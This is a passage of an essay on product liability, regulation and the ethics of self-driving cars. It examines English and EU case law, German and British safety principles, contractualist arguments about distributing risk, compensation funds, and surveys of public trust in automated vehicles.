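English judges have since become more willing to weigh benefits. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of an artificial hip had fractured about three years after surgery. The High Court found no defect, reasoning that safety is relative and that courts must weigh a product's potential benefits against its risks (McAdams, *Product liability revisited*, 2017). The court also accepted that it can matter how easily a manufacturer could have reduced the risk. The ruling rejected much of the blood case's framework, but *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) criticizes it for giving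 little guidance on when a product is defective.

*Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned artificial hips whose metal surfaces rubbed together and shed debris that could damage the surrounding tissue. The court compared their early failure rate with that of conventional hips. The patients lost because they had not proved that the rate was materially higher. The UK Supreme Court approved the approach of both hip cases in passing in 2022, according to a guide from the barristers' chambers 2TG (2022).

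A robotaxi company would prefer a court to follow *Gee*, the artificial hip case, rather than the blood case, because it could then present evidence of the injuries its cars prevent. It might still lose. If courts may consider how easily a manufacturer could have reduced a risk, the worker can point to the same simple rule about cones as in an American court. *Gee* also compared one artificial hip with others, not with going without a hip replacement.

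Hip patients also receive both the benefit and the risk, and they can discuss them with a surgeon. The road worker benefits from safer traffic like everyone else, but he bears far more than his share of the danger from cars that fail to detect cones.

None of the English rulings binds courts in the EU, and the Court of Justice has not decided how much a product's benefits should count. English law is unsettled too. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation called *Product liability*. *Product liability* notes uncertainty about what courts should consider when they assess safety, and proposes a clearer framework for defects and a definition of products that includes AI systems.

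### The case for judging the whole system

Several European scholars have argued against judging AI by a single event. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French law professor, thinks courts should not test for a defect by asking whether a human would have avoided the accident. A machine that prevents many accidents will still cause some that a person would have avoided, and this test would make it look defective each time. The German law professors Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal want courts to judge the system's overall performance, much as Geistfeld proposed in the United States.

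Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) came to a similar view in *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*. AI systems approach problems differently from people, so their errors may be harder for people to predict. This makes it difficult to separate acceptable autonomous behavior from unacceptable errors, and Buiten and colleagues suggest courts may need to define a defect by the overall failure rate. Two companies supported the project, including Google, Waymo's sister company, but neither was responsible for its conclusions.

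Borghetti is right that a single crash is weak evidence of how well a system drives. But to judge a system by its overall crash rate, someone has to decide what rate is good enough. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 injury crashes and three competing systems cause 20, 30 and 40. If human drivers are the benchmark, none of the three systems is ever defective, even when its maker could easily have prevented a crash. If the best system is the benchmark, the other two are defective even in crashes that nobody could have avoided. Article 7 rules out the second result, at least when the only argument for a defect is that a better product exists.

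The preamble's examples also fit poorly with a test based on averages. A bottling plant may have an excellent record, with only one bottle in ten million exploding, but the person holding that bottle still benefits from the presumption. Buiten and colleagues themselves recommend that liability rules protect people equally whether or not a product uses AI. A fleet-wide defense available only to AI products would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

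Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University doubts that the traditional idea of a defect suits AI. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Duffourc argues that AI products exhibit behavior, while traditional products have a fixed condition, and that the law can hold people to standards of behavior but not products. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wants to rebuild the test used in Australia, which largely copied the EU's 1985 rules. These concerns are serious for something like a chatbot, where people may have no settled idea of what counts as safe, but less serious for a car near a row of cones, since people already know how anything that drives should behave there.

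### May people expect a car never to make a beginner's mistake?

The law does not require this expectation to be an accurate prediction, and it would not be one, because any large fleet will eventually drive into a closed lane. According to Legal 500's account of *Gee*, the test is objective and concerns what people generally are entitled to expect, not what the claimant actually expected. In the blood case, the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood even though nobody could guarantee it.

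People's actual expectations would be a bad standard. Some drivers trusted Autopilot to stop for parked vehicles when it often did not. Others have watched videos of robotaxis having trouble with traffic cones and may now expect very little. Such a standard would be stricter for a company known for careful engineering than for one whose cars were known for mistakes.

The company could object that "beginner's mistake" is a category based on what people find easy. People notice cones easily, while software is better at other things, such as watching in every direction at once. It may seem unfair for the public to demand the strengths of both.

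The best reason for the public to expect a self-driving car to handle situations that people reliably handle is that others depend on drivers to get them right. A road crew can work a few feet from traffic only because drivers almost always stay on their side of the cones. The workers need to know where cars will go, even if they have no opinion about how software recognizes objects. Children getting off a school bus depend on drivers in the same way. But nobody can rely on a car to avoid every child who runs out from behind a van, because even a very good driver sometimes could not stop.

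This justifies a strict expectation in ordinary conditions, but not in all of them. If a storm had knocked over most of the cones, a careful driver might also have missed the closure, and the worker's case would be weaker. He could still argue that people are entitled to expect more of a car whose laser sensors work in the dark.

Holding the company to this expectation need not cost it much. Suppose its 4,000 cars encounter 100,000 closed lanes a year and enter ten of them, and one entry in 20 causes a serious injury that costs €3 million. The company would pay an average of €1.5 million a year, or about €1 per car per day. It could insure against that and still keep its cars on the road while it improved the software.

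### Can warnings or publicity lower the expectation?

Warnings would do little to protect the company from liability. According to the preamble, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Instructions do count as part of a product's presentation, and they can matter when they give the user a real choice. A Tesla owner who reads that Autosteer is meant for highways can leave it off elsewhere. But a robotaxi company decides where its cars go, so a warning that they handle closed lanes badly would mostly be evidence that the company knew about the danger and sent them out anyway.

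A warning on the car's doors, however clear, would not help the road worker, because he would see it only about a second before the car hit him. The company also could not rely on terms that its passengers had accepted in an app. The directive's test is what the public at large may expect, and contracts cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under it.

Publicity reaches everyone, so after enough news reports the whole public might know that robotaxis sometimes drive into closed lanes. Under the reasoning of the blood case, though, the danger would also have to be socially accepted. People accept that kitchen knives cut because a knife has to cut to be useful. They have no similar reason to accept robotaxis driving into closed lanes, since a robotaxi can be useful without doing so.

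Official reactions are evidence of whether society accepts a risk. Under Article 7, a European court would have to take into account interventions such as California's freeway ban and Waymo's recalls over closed lanes. These interventions suggest that the failure became well known but was not accepted.

A company would have a better argument if a parliament had openly debated this danger and decided to tolerate it for the sake of fewer deaths overall. General approval to operate, which Britain and Germany provide for, does not amount to accepting that cars will drive into road crews. Approval also does not protect a manufacturer from liability under the directive, which makes an exception only when complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

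## Whether lives saved can justify deaths of a new kind

In the invented example, machines cut a country's yearly road deaths from 1,000 to 300, but 50 of the 300 die in ways that no competent driver would cause. Courts can largely avoid asking whether this trade is fair, because they decide what one company owes one injured person. Governments that license driverless cars have to face the question, and Germany and Britain have both tried to answer it.

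### Germany's two rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 experts appointed by Germany's transport minister, drew up 20 rules. One allows the state to license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition known as a *positive risk balance*. If this condition is met, technically unavoidable risks are no reason to refuse a license. Another rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another.

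These rules seem to conflict. A regulator who approves the machines because 300 deaths are fewer than 1,000 appears to offset the 50 new victims against the people the machines save. The commission drew its ban partly from a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments.

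The commission answered that a regulator does not know who will die. The passengers on a hijacked plane are particular people who gain nothing from the order to fire, whereas the victims of a car programmed to minimize their number could be anyone. The commission thought such programming could be justifiable if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure", because it would then have been in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later killed. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance.

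The commission still called every killing by an automated vehicle a wrong. It compared such a death to one caused by a faulty airbag, for which the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution one could reasonably expect.

Taken literally, "in equal measure" would rule out almost every safety technology. Airbags, for example, protect people in cars far more than pedestrians. A more workable reading is that nobody's risk may rise. The commission also expected manufacturers to keep improving systems they had already delivered, so a positive risk balance would not excuse a fault they could reasonably fix.

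### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain set a higher standard than the average driver. Section 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also aims to make British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles, as the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains.

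The consultation's draft principles, published on June 17, 2026, cover both overall safety and the risk to each group of road users. Under the sixth of the ten principles, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

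The draft principle is weaker than the government's explanation of it, in which the government says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The word "disproportionate" in the principle seems to allow a small increase in one group's risk if other people benefit a great deal. The draft does not specify how large an increase would be too large.

The draft also covers some failures that people would not make. Vehicles are expected to obey temporary restrictions, such as roadworks, and to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The government decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce meaningful crash statistics, and proposes to test behavior instead. A car that often drove into closed lanes should therefore fail, however few crashes it had.

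### Why each person has reason to accept the risk

The German commission's reasoning resembles an earlier argument by two philosophers in Munich, one of whom, Julian Nida-Rümelin, also addressed the commission. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) was a response to the American philosopher Patrick Lin, who had imagined self-driving cars halving the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads. Lin found it troubling that the net saving of 16,000 lives might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 others killed.

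Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin believe that a liberal state may not violate one person's right to life for the benefit of others, however many, so they could not simply reply that 20,000 is more than 4,000. They argue instead that the cars need not sacrifice anyone's interests, because whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time, not on how things turn out. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is much safer than going by boat, a friend who recommends flying has given good advice even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a modern glued-in windshield may occasionally delay rescuers until a crash victim bleeds to death, but having one was still in that person's interest.

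If the machines in the example reduce everyone's risk, then the 50 people who die because of inhuman failures too had good reason to choose the machines before anyone knew who would die. This is often called an argument from prior consent, although nobody asks these people, and the argument relies only on their having had good reason to agree.

Frick (2015) developed a more exact version in *Contractualism and social risk*. Contractualists hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to every person it affects. They do not let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a severe loss to one, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. They compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, and choose the option for which that complaint is weakest.

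Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when the harm is uncertain. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's approach with an example in which a virus will kill one million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint before the outcome | Strongest complaint after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves every child but paralyzes one leg | 0 | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
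| Has a 99.9% chance of working for each child | 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| Is certain to fail 1,000 children whose names are known | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

Frick judges complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known, so he prefers the vaccine with the 0.1% risk of death. This vaccine is also the best choice for each individual child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, a 99.9% chance of full health is worth 9.99, which is better than life with a paralyzed leg. Whatever happens, the people who chose this vaccine can tell every family that they did what was best for that child.

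Robotaxis resemble this vaccine if their failures could affect anyone, but if it is clear in advance who will be hurt, they resemble the vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 known children.

### The complaint of the person who dies

Other contractualists measure complaints by the harm people end up suffering. When a million children each have a 0.1% risk of death, some will almost certainly die, and each of them loses a whole life rather than a thousandth of one. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes Sophia Reibetanz's view that such a person's complaint should reflect the full harm, even if nobody can identify the person beforehand. On this view, the vaccine that paralyzes a leg is the right choice because it is the only one that kills nobody.

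Rüger defends this approach with an example. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. A bystander must choose which boxes the villain will shoot at. Shooting at the ordinary box will kill the person inside, while shooting at the others will disfigure 25 people, reducing the value of each one's life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will say that Zeta should live.

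If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected value is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's approach therefore favors letting the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change the answer.

The example is far-fetched, but driverless cars raise a similar problem. Suppose a company's software fails to recognize a certain kind of tricycle. People who ride these tricycles are in danger from the day the software is released, but until someone notices the pattern, the risk appears to be spread across all road users. During that time, the argument from prior consent would justify using the software, and the company could preserve that justification by never studying whom its cars hit.

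Frick's partial answer, according to Rüger, is to let people act on incomplete information only when finding out more would take more effort or money than one can reasonably expect of them. Sorting crashes and near misses by type of road user takes little effort, so a company that had not done so could not rely on the argument. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* takes a middle position, in which a complaint is weaker if the harm was objectively unlikely, but not merely because nobody knew whom it would affect. The tricycle riders would presumably have a strong complaint on that view, since the fault was there all along.

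Counting the victim's complaint in full can also forbid too much. Parts occasionally fall off airplanes, and eventually one will severely injure somebody on the ground who never flies. If that person's complaint counts in full, it outweighs any single passenger's interest in flying, and air travel would have to stop. Endörfer notes that this result is counterintuitive.

The victim's complaint is not a good argument for keeping human drivers, because human drivers kill people too. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver loses as much as a worker killed by a robotaxi. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, it seems reasonable to choose the option with fewer deaths, here 300 rather than 1,000.

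The complaint is much stronger against a company that could have fixed the fault. If a software update would have saved the worker without endangering anyone else, the company cannot justify his death by pointing to the people its cars saved, because it could have saved him as well.

### When one group's risk rises

The argument from prior consent depends on everyone's risk falling. Suppose now that the country has one million people instead of ten million, and that 50,000 of them are cyclists. Human drivers killed 25 cyclists a year. The machines kill 50 cyclists and 250 other people a year. More cyclists die because the machines sometimes fail to recognize a bicycle in plain view, and all the victims of inhuman failures are cyclists.

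| | Number of people | Deaths a year, human drivers | Deaths a year, machines | Yearly risk per 100,000, human drivers | Yearly risk per 100,000, machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 50,000 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 975 | 250 | 103 | 26 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 30 |

If autonomous cars cut the average risk by 70% but double the risk to cyclists, the argument that the cars are in everyone's interest fails for cyclists. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this limit and write that the existence of such a group could pose a major ethical problem for introducing autonomous cars.

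But banning the machines would be a poor solution, because it would save 25 cyclists a year while 725 other people would die. Frick's approach can explain this without adding up lives. The machines raise each cyclist's yearly risk of death by 50 in 100,000, while a ban would raise everyone else's by about 76 in 100,000, so everyone else has the stronger complaint.

That answer depends on the size of the population. In a country of ten million people with the same numbers of cyclists and deaths, a ban would raise everyone else's risk by only about 7 in 100,000. The cyclists would then have the stronger complaint, and Frick's approach would favor the ban. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the ban would still lead to 725 deaths in order to save 25 lives.

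Regulators usually have other options. Suppose engineers can make the cars slow down near cyclists and give them more room. This cuts cyclist deaths from 50 to 25 but causes 60 more deaths among other people, perhaps because drivers behind do not expect the cars to brake. Total deaths rise from 300 to 335, but no group is worse off than it was with human drivers.

Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would reject this change. It still seems fair, because without it cyclists would be harmed by a technology that benefits everyone else. The case would be weaker if protecting them meant losing 500 lives instead of 35. In practice, slowing down near cyclists may mostly lengthen trips, which makes the decision easier.

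*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), a report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than with comparable conventional driving. Each new model and update would have to meet this requirement separately, so a company could not use a good fleet average to excuse a bad update. Other benefits, such as less congestion, could not make up for more physical harm.

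The group also wanted cars to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, regulators could require cars to be extra cautious around them. The group would accept this only if no other category ended up worse off than it is today, and the version with 335 deaths meets that condition.

A rule that protects every group requires someone to decide which groups count. The expert group's examples are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. Statistics for these categories could easily hide a danger to road workers or to children getting off school buses. But if the categories are narrow enough, some group's risk will always rise. An example is people standing behind a row of cones when a car misreads it. A sensible compromise is to count groups whose members can tell in advance that they belong, because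 they have reason to object before anything has happened. They might belong because of their job, a disability or how they travel.

Small groups are also hard to measure, as the IIHS data on cyclists showed. The British consultation cites Waymo's own research, which covers 56.7 million miles and reports 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. If those figures are right, real cyclists are much better off than the invented ones. The consultation cites no figure for road workers.

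### Does it matter how people die?

Suppose that the 50 deaths from inhuman failures could happen to anyone and that everyone's risk falls. Some people would still consider them worse than 50 ordinary deaths. Since the machines cause 750 fewer ordinary deaths than human drivers, they would be worse overall only if each of the 50 counted as more than 15 ordinary deaths. But a much smaller difference could affect the choice between two versions of the software. If one version causes 300 deaths, including the 50, and another causes 320 deaths, all ordinary, the second is better if each of the 50 counts as more than 1.4 ordinary deaths.

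When a self-driving car kills someone because it missed traffic cones that any competent driver would have seen, the death seems preventable, which is one reason to give it extra weight. But the manufacturer may not have been able to prevent it. Engineers may struggle to remove an error that no child would make, while a better sensor might cheaply prevent an ordinary crash in heavy rain. If a repair could prevent deaths of either kind, that is a good reason to demand it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit manufacturers' liability so that it doesn't deter them from developing safer cars, but they make an exception for cases like the Ford Pinto, whose maker knew of major safety defects and thought fixing them would cost too much.

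Failures unlike those of human drivers may also make people feel helpless. A pedestrian can see that a driver is looking at a phone and wait, but cannot see that a self-driving car is about to misread a row of cones. This can frighten people, and some may give up cycling as a result. Regulators should count these effects as harms in addition to the deaths, but the effects do not make each death worse. Many victims of human drivers are just as helpless, such as someone waiting at a red light who is hit from behind by a drunk driver.

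A better reason concerns people who take proper care. Suppose the average person's risk is 100 in 100,000 a year with human drivers, but a sober and attentive driver's is 25. If everyone switched to machines and had a risk of 30, the average would fall by 70%, but the careful driver's risk would rise by a fifth. Her complaint would be legitimate, but it would be the same as the cyclists', that the change puts her in more danger. If the machines reduced her risk to 20, it is hard to see why she should prefer 25 just because the crashes would be more familiar. The British standard has an advantage here, because a machine at least as safe as a careful and competent driver is less likely to make careful people worse off.

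The people the machines kill may also have been more careful than the people they save. Some of the 1,000 killed with human drivers are reckless drivers who caused the crashes they died in, while a worker hit by a machine behind a row of cones has done nothing wrong. Suppose there are 300 such drivers and someone takes the harsh view that their deaths should not count. The machines would still reduce other deaths from 700 to at most 300.

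One can argue that the kind of failure does not matter in itself, because a person killed by a bizarre error loses as much as a person killed by an ordinary one. Parents would be foolish to choose a 100 in 100,000 risk of death for their child over a 30 in 100,000 risk because the causes of the higher risk were easier to understand. A government that made that choice for them would be letting more children die to avoid a kind of accident that people find disturbing. Surveys can show how many people consider deaths from bizarre errors unfair, but not whether those people are right.

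This argument is convincing as long as the risks are fairly distributed, but failures that a person would avoid still matter to engineers. A car that misses an obvious row of cones may have other undiscovered weaknesses, so the error deserves a thorough investigation even if it hurt no one.

### Compensation without proof of a defect

If a few people are hurt so that others can travel more safely, the others could at least pay for their injuries. Endörfer argues that prior consent cannot explain even this modest idea. In an example borrowed from another philosopher, Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses his arm when a piece of a passing airplane falls on him. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. Compensation could be $500,000 for each person who is hurt or 50 cents for everyone at risk.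 Both offers have the same expected value before the accident, so the argument from prior consent gives no reason to prefer the first. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that the 50 cents was his compensation.

Someone might reply that people prefer insurance because they dislike risk. Endörfer answers that if the risk was small, a somewhat larger advance payment would overcome this preference, and Jeb would still get no help.

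The same choice arises for the cyclists. If compensation for a death is $3 million, each cyclist's additional risk is worth $1,500 a year. Paying that to all 50,000 cyclists would cost $75 million, the same as paying $3 million for each of the 25 additional deaths. Most people would probably think the money should go to the bereaved families. The victim's complaint may therefore justify compensation without being strong enough to keep the cars off the road.

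In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose a scheme that would pay victims without proof of a defect, much as workers' compensation covers injuries at work regardless of fault. Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund, which would compensate passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others for any bodily injury arising from the vehicles' operation. The fund would cover medical bills and lost wages, and pay fixed amounts for substantial pain and suffering. In return, victims could generally no longer sue over a defect.

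A compensation fund would remove an unfairness in the European rules, which make it easier to prove a defect after a bizarre failure than after a familiar kind of crash. A worker hit behind a row of cones and a pedestrian hit in heavy rain could both claim from the fund. Abraham and Rabin reject Geistfeld's proposal to protect manufacturers whose vehicles are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. They point out that a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

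The scheme's main weakness is its timing. Abraham and Rabin would not introduce it until about a quarter of registered vehicles in the United States are highly automated. Driverless cars are still a tiny share of the country's vehicles, so people injured by them in the next few years would have to sue. Abraham and Rabin considered letting manufacturers join early but feared that those with badly designed vehicles would join to avoid lawsuits instead of improving their designs.

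The scheme could also become the kind of tax on safety that Geistfeld warned about, because manufacturers would pay even for crashes that nobody could have prevented. A proposal published by the Cato Institute addresses the problem by making automakers liable for accidents involving all cars, including those that people drive. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would instead charge the users of autonomous cars through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. They reason that all users impose similar risks on others and that luck determines whose car hits somebody.

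Compensation can support the family of someone who has died, but it does little for the victim and does not reduce anyone's risk. The cyclists in the hypothetical example would still be twice as likely to die as before, and a company might decide that paying for their deaths was cheaper than fixing its software. Charging each manufacturer according to its own record would make that less likely, but only if the payments were large enough.

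A fund that pays without an investigation into what went wrong also leaves families without an explanation. Bonnefon and colleagues treat compensation, blame and the duty to explain a crash as separate matters, and want to avoid both scapegoating and impunity for preventable harm. If victims give up the right to sue over defects, they also lose the chance to obtain a company's internal records in court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggested an independent public agency to study accidents involving automated vehicles. A compensation fund would increase the need for such an agency, because someone other than the victims would have to investigate.

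## How people react to machine errors

People's reactions to machine errors affect who rides in driverless cars, what juries award and how patient regulators are with a flawed fleet. Most of the evidence comes from asking people about imaginary cars, and their answers may differ from what they do with real ones.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China to estimate indirectly how much safer self-driving vehicles must be for people to accept them as readily as human-driven ones. One group of 260 people judged risks from self-driving vehicles, and the other 239 judged the same risks from vehicles with human drivers. Each person rated the acceptability of a series of death rates, ranging from one in 1,000 people a year to one in 10 million. For each group, the researchers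 fitted a curve relating the death rate to the share of people who accepted it, then compared the rates at which the two groups reached the same level of acceptance. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to reach the same level.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and also covered lesser harms. The table shows how many times as safe a self-driving vehicle had to be for people to accept it as readily as a human-driven one.

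| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Waymo's cars are about five times as safe as human drivers when measured by injury crashes, so they would pass the test for injuries in both countries.

These thresholds poorly predict what people would tolerate, though. Half of the Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than one person in 100,000 a year, but it killed 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. Most of these people called the risks of human driving unacceptable, yet they live with it every day. The ratio between the thresholds for the two kinds of vehicle is probably more informative than either threshold alone, since both groups had the same chance to exaggerate.

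### Is it because people overrate their own driving?

Americans also want a self-driving car to be much safer than the average driver before they will ride in it. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a national sample of 1,745 people how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would get in. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the self-driving car to be safer.

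Some of this confidence could be justified. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other nine tenths have a crash rate 44% below average, so a machine only 10% safer than average would be less safe than most drivers. In a second study, the researchers therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers instead. Only half of drivers can be in the better half, but the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

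A third study, of 1,925 people recruited online, tested the effect of correcting this belief. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then ranked their own driving lower, at about the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and became less demanding about human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change. On average, participants wanted self-driving cars to be safer than 79% of drivers, but human drivers to be safer than only 68%. Overconfidence is associated with high demands, but it is probably not the main reason people are stricter with machines.

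Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. Students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, which the researchers' statistical analysis linked to lower trust rather than greater fear. It is hard to tell whether this is prejudice against machines, because some students may not have believed that the car was as safe as they were told.

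### What recent surveys found

Most Americans do not think driverless cars are safer at all, so whether five times as safe is enough may not matter to them. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adult citizens, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose the driverless car. When respondents compared the driverless car with a car they drove themselves, 72% chose their own driving and 8% the driverless car. The difference between the two comparisons is modest, which is another reason to doubt that overconfidence in their own driving explains most of the distrust.

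People in the same poll worried about kinds of failure that a crash rate can hide. As disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose technical malfunctions and 53% chose difficulty with unexpected situations. Only 17% named fewer accidents as an advantage. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) describes AAA Foundation research in which malfunction was also the most common concern among American drivers.

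The trend is unclear. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues found that comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025. But according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% in a year, though six in ten were still afraid. In an earlier YouGov poll, *Driverless Cars poll results*, 42% expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, and 16% expected a decrease. By May 2026 those figures were 34% and 21%.

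In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. A ride may well reassure people, but those who were already comfortable are also more likely to have taken one. Living near the cars does not seem to be enough to reassure people. In *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), most of the 1,280 residents surveyed in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, were still skeptical that such services are safe.

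### Do easy errors cost more trust than hard ones?

The surveys show that people worry about malfunctions, but not whether some kinds of error damage trust more than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also performed worse overall.

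*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes two studies that compared errors on easy and hard tasks. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people considered a predictive model less accurate when its errors came on tasks labeled "easy" than on tasks labeled "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss also found that an error on an easy task lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than an error on a hard one. One hypothesis is that errors on easy tasks surprise users more and leave them less sure how well the tool performs.

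Judging general ability from a single mistake works well for people. Suppose one driver in 100 is drunk or otherwise unfit, and such drivers enter one in every 1,000 closed lanes they encounter, while other drivers enter one in a million. If a car drives through the cones into a closed lane, there is about a 91% chance that its driver is unfit, and anyone nearby should expect bad driving in general. The same inference can go wrong with a machine, because software that misreads cones may still be excellent at avoiding rear-end collisions. People then lose more trust in the machine than the error justifies, though it is reasonable for them to trust it less around cones.

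There is little direct evidence about how people react to mistakes that a person would not make. Most of these experiments varied how hard a task was, or how hard people thought it was, rather than whether a person would have made the same mistake. Mistakes on hard tasks are usually ones a person might make, but a machine can also misread a difficult X-ray in a way no doctor would. Raux and Dreyfuss came closer in a field experiment with an AI system that gave parenting advice. Potential users lost more trust after unhelpful answers they would not expect from a person than after equally unhelpful answers that seemed more human. Nobody was in danger in that experiment either. A better test would be to describe two fleets of self-driving cars with the same number of injuries, one that makes familiar mistakes and one that drives into closed lanes, and ask people which they would allow in their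 city.

People react strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Koehler and Gershoff call this kind of harm betrayal. A company that sells its cars as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction when one of them kills somebody.

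### Who gets the blame?

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to divide the blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could override the first. The researchers varied whether each driver was a person or a machine (Kahl, 2021, *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*). In some crashes, the secondary driver overrode a correct decision. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to step in.

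When only one driver had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the person. Many of the Autopilot crashes resemble the second situation, and the *Benavides* jury also put most of the fault on the driver, although that is only one verdict. The researchers were more worried about the public underreacting to faulty software in such cases than overreacting.

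*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports three experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, about crashes that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The driverless car stood out, so people more readily imagined what it could have done to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

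The two results are compatible because the crashes differ in who else people can blame. In a car with shared control, people can blame a person for not paying attention, which is a familiar kind of failure. A driverless car has no such person inside, and the car is also the most unusual thing in the story. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, companies that sell driver assistance will be blamed less than they deserve, and robotaxi companies will sometimes be blamed for crashes they did not cause.

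Kahl points out that if people put most of the blame on a machine for a wrong intervention but little for a missed one, its manufacturer has a reason to make the emergency system intervene less often, even if more people die as a result.

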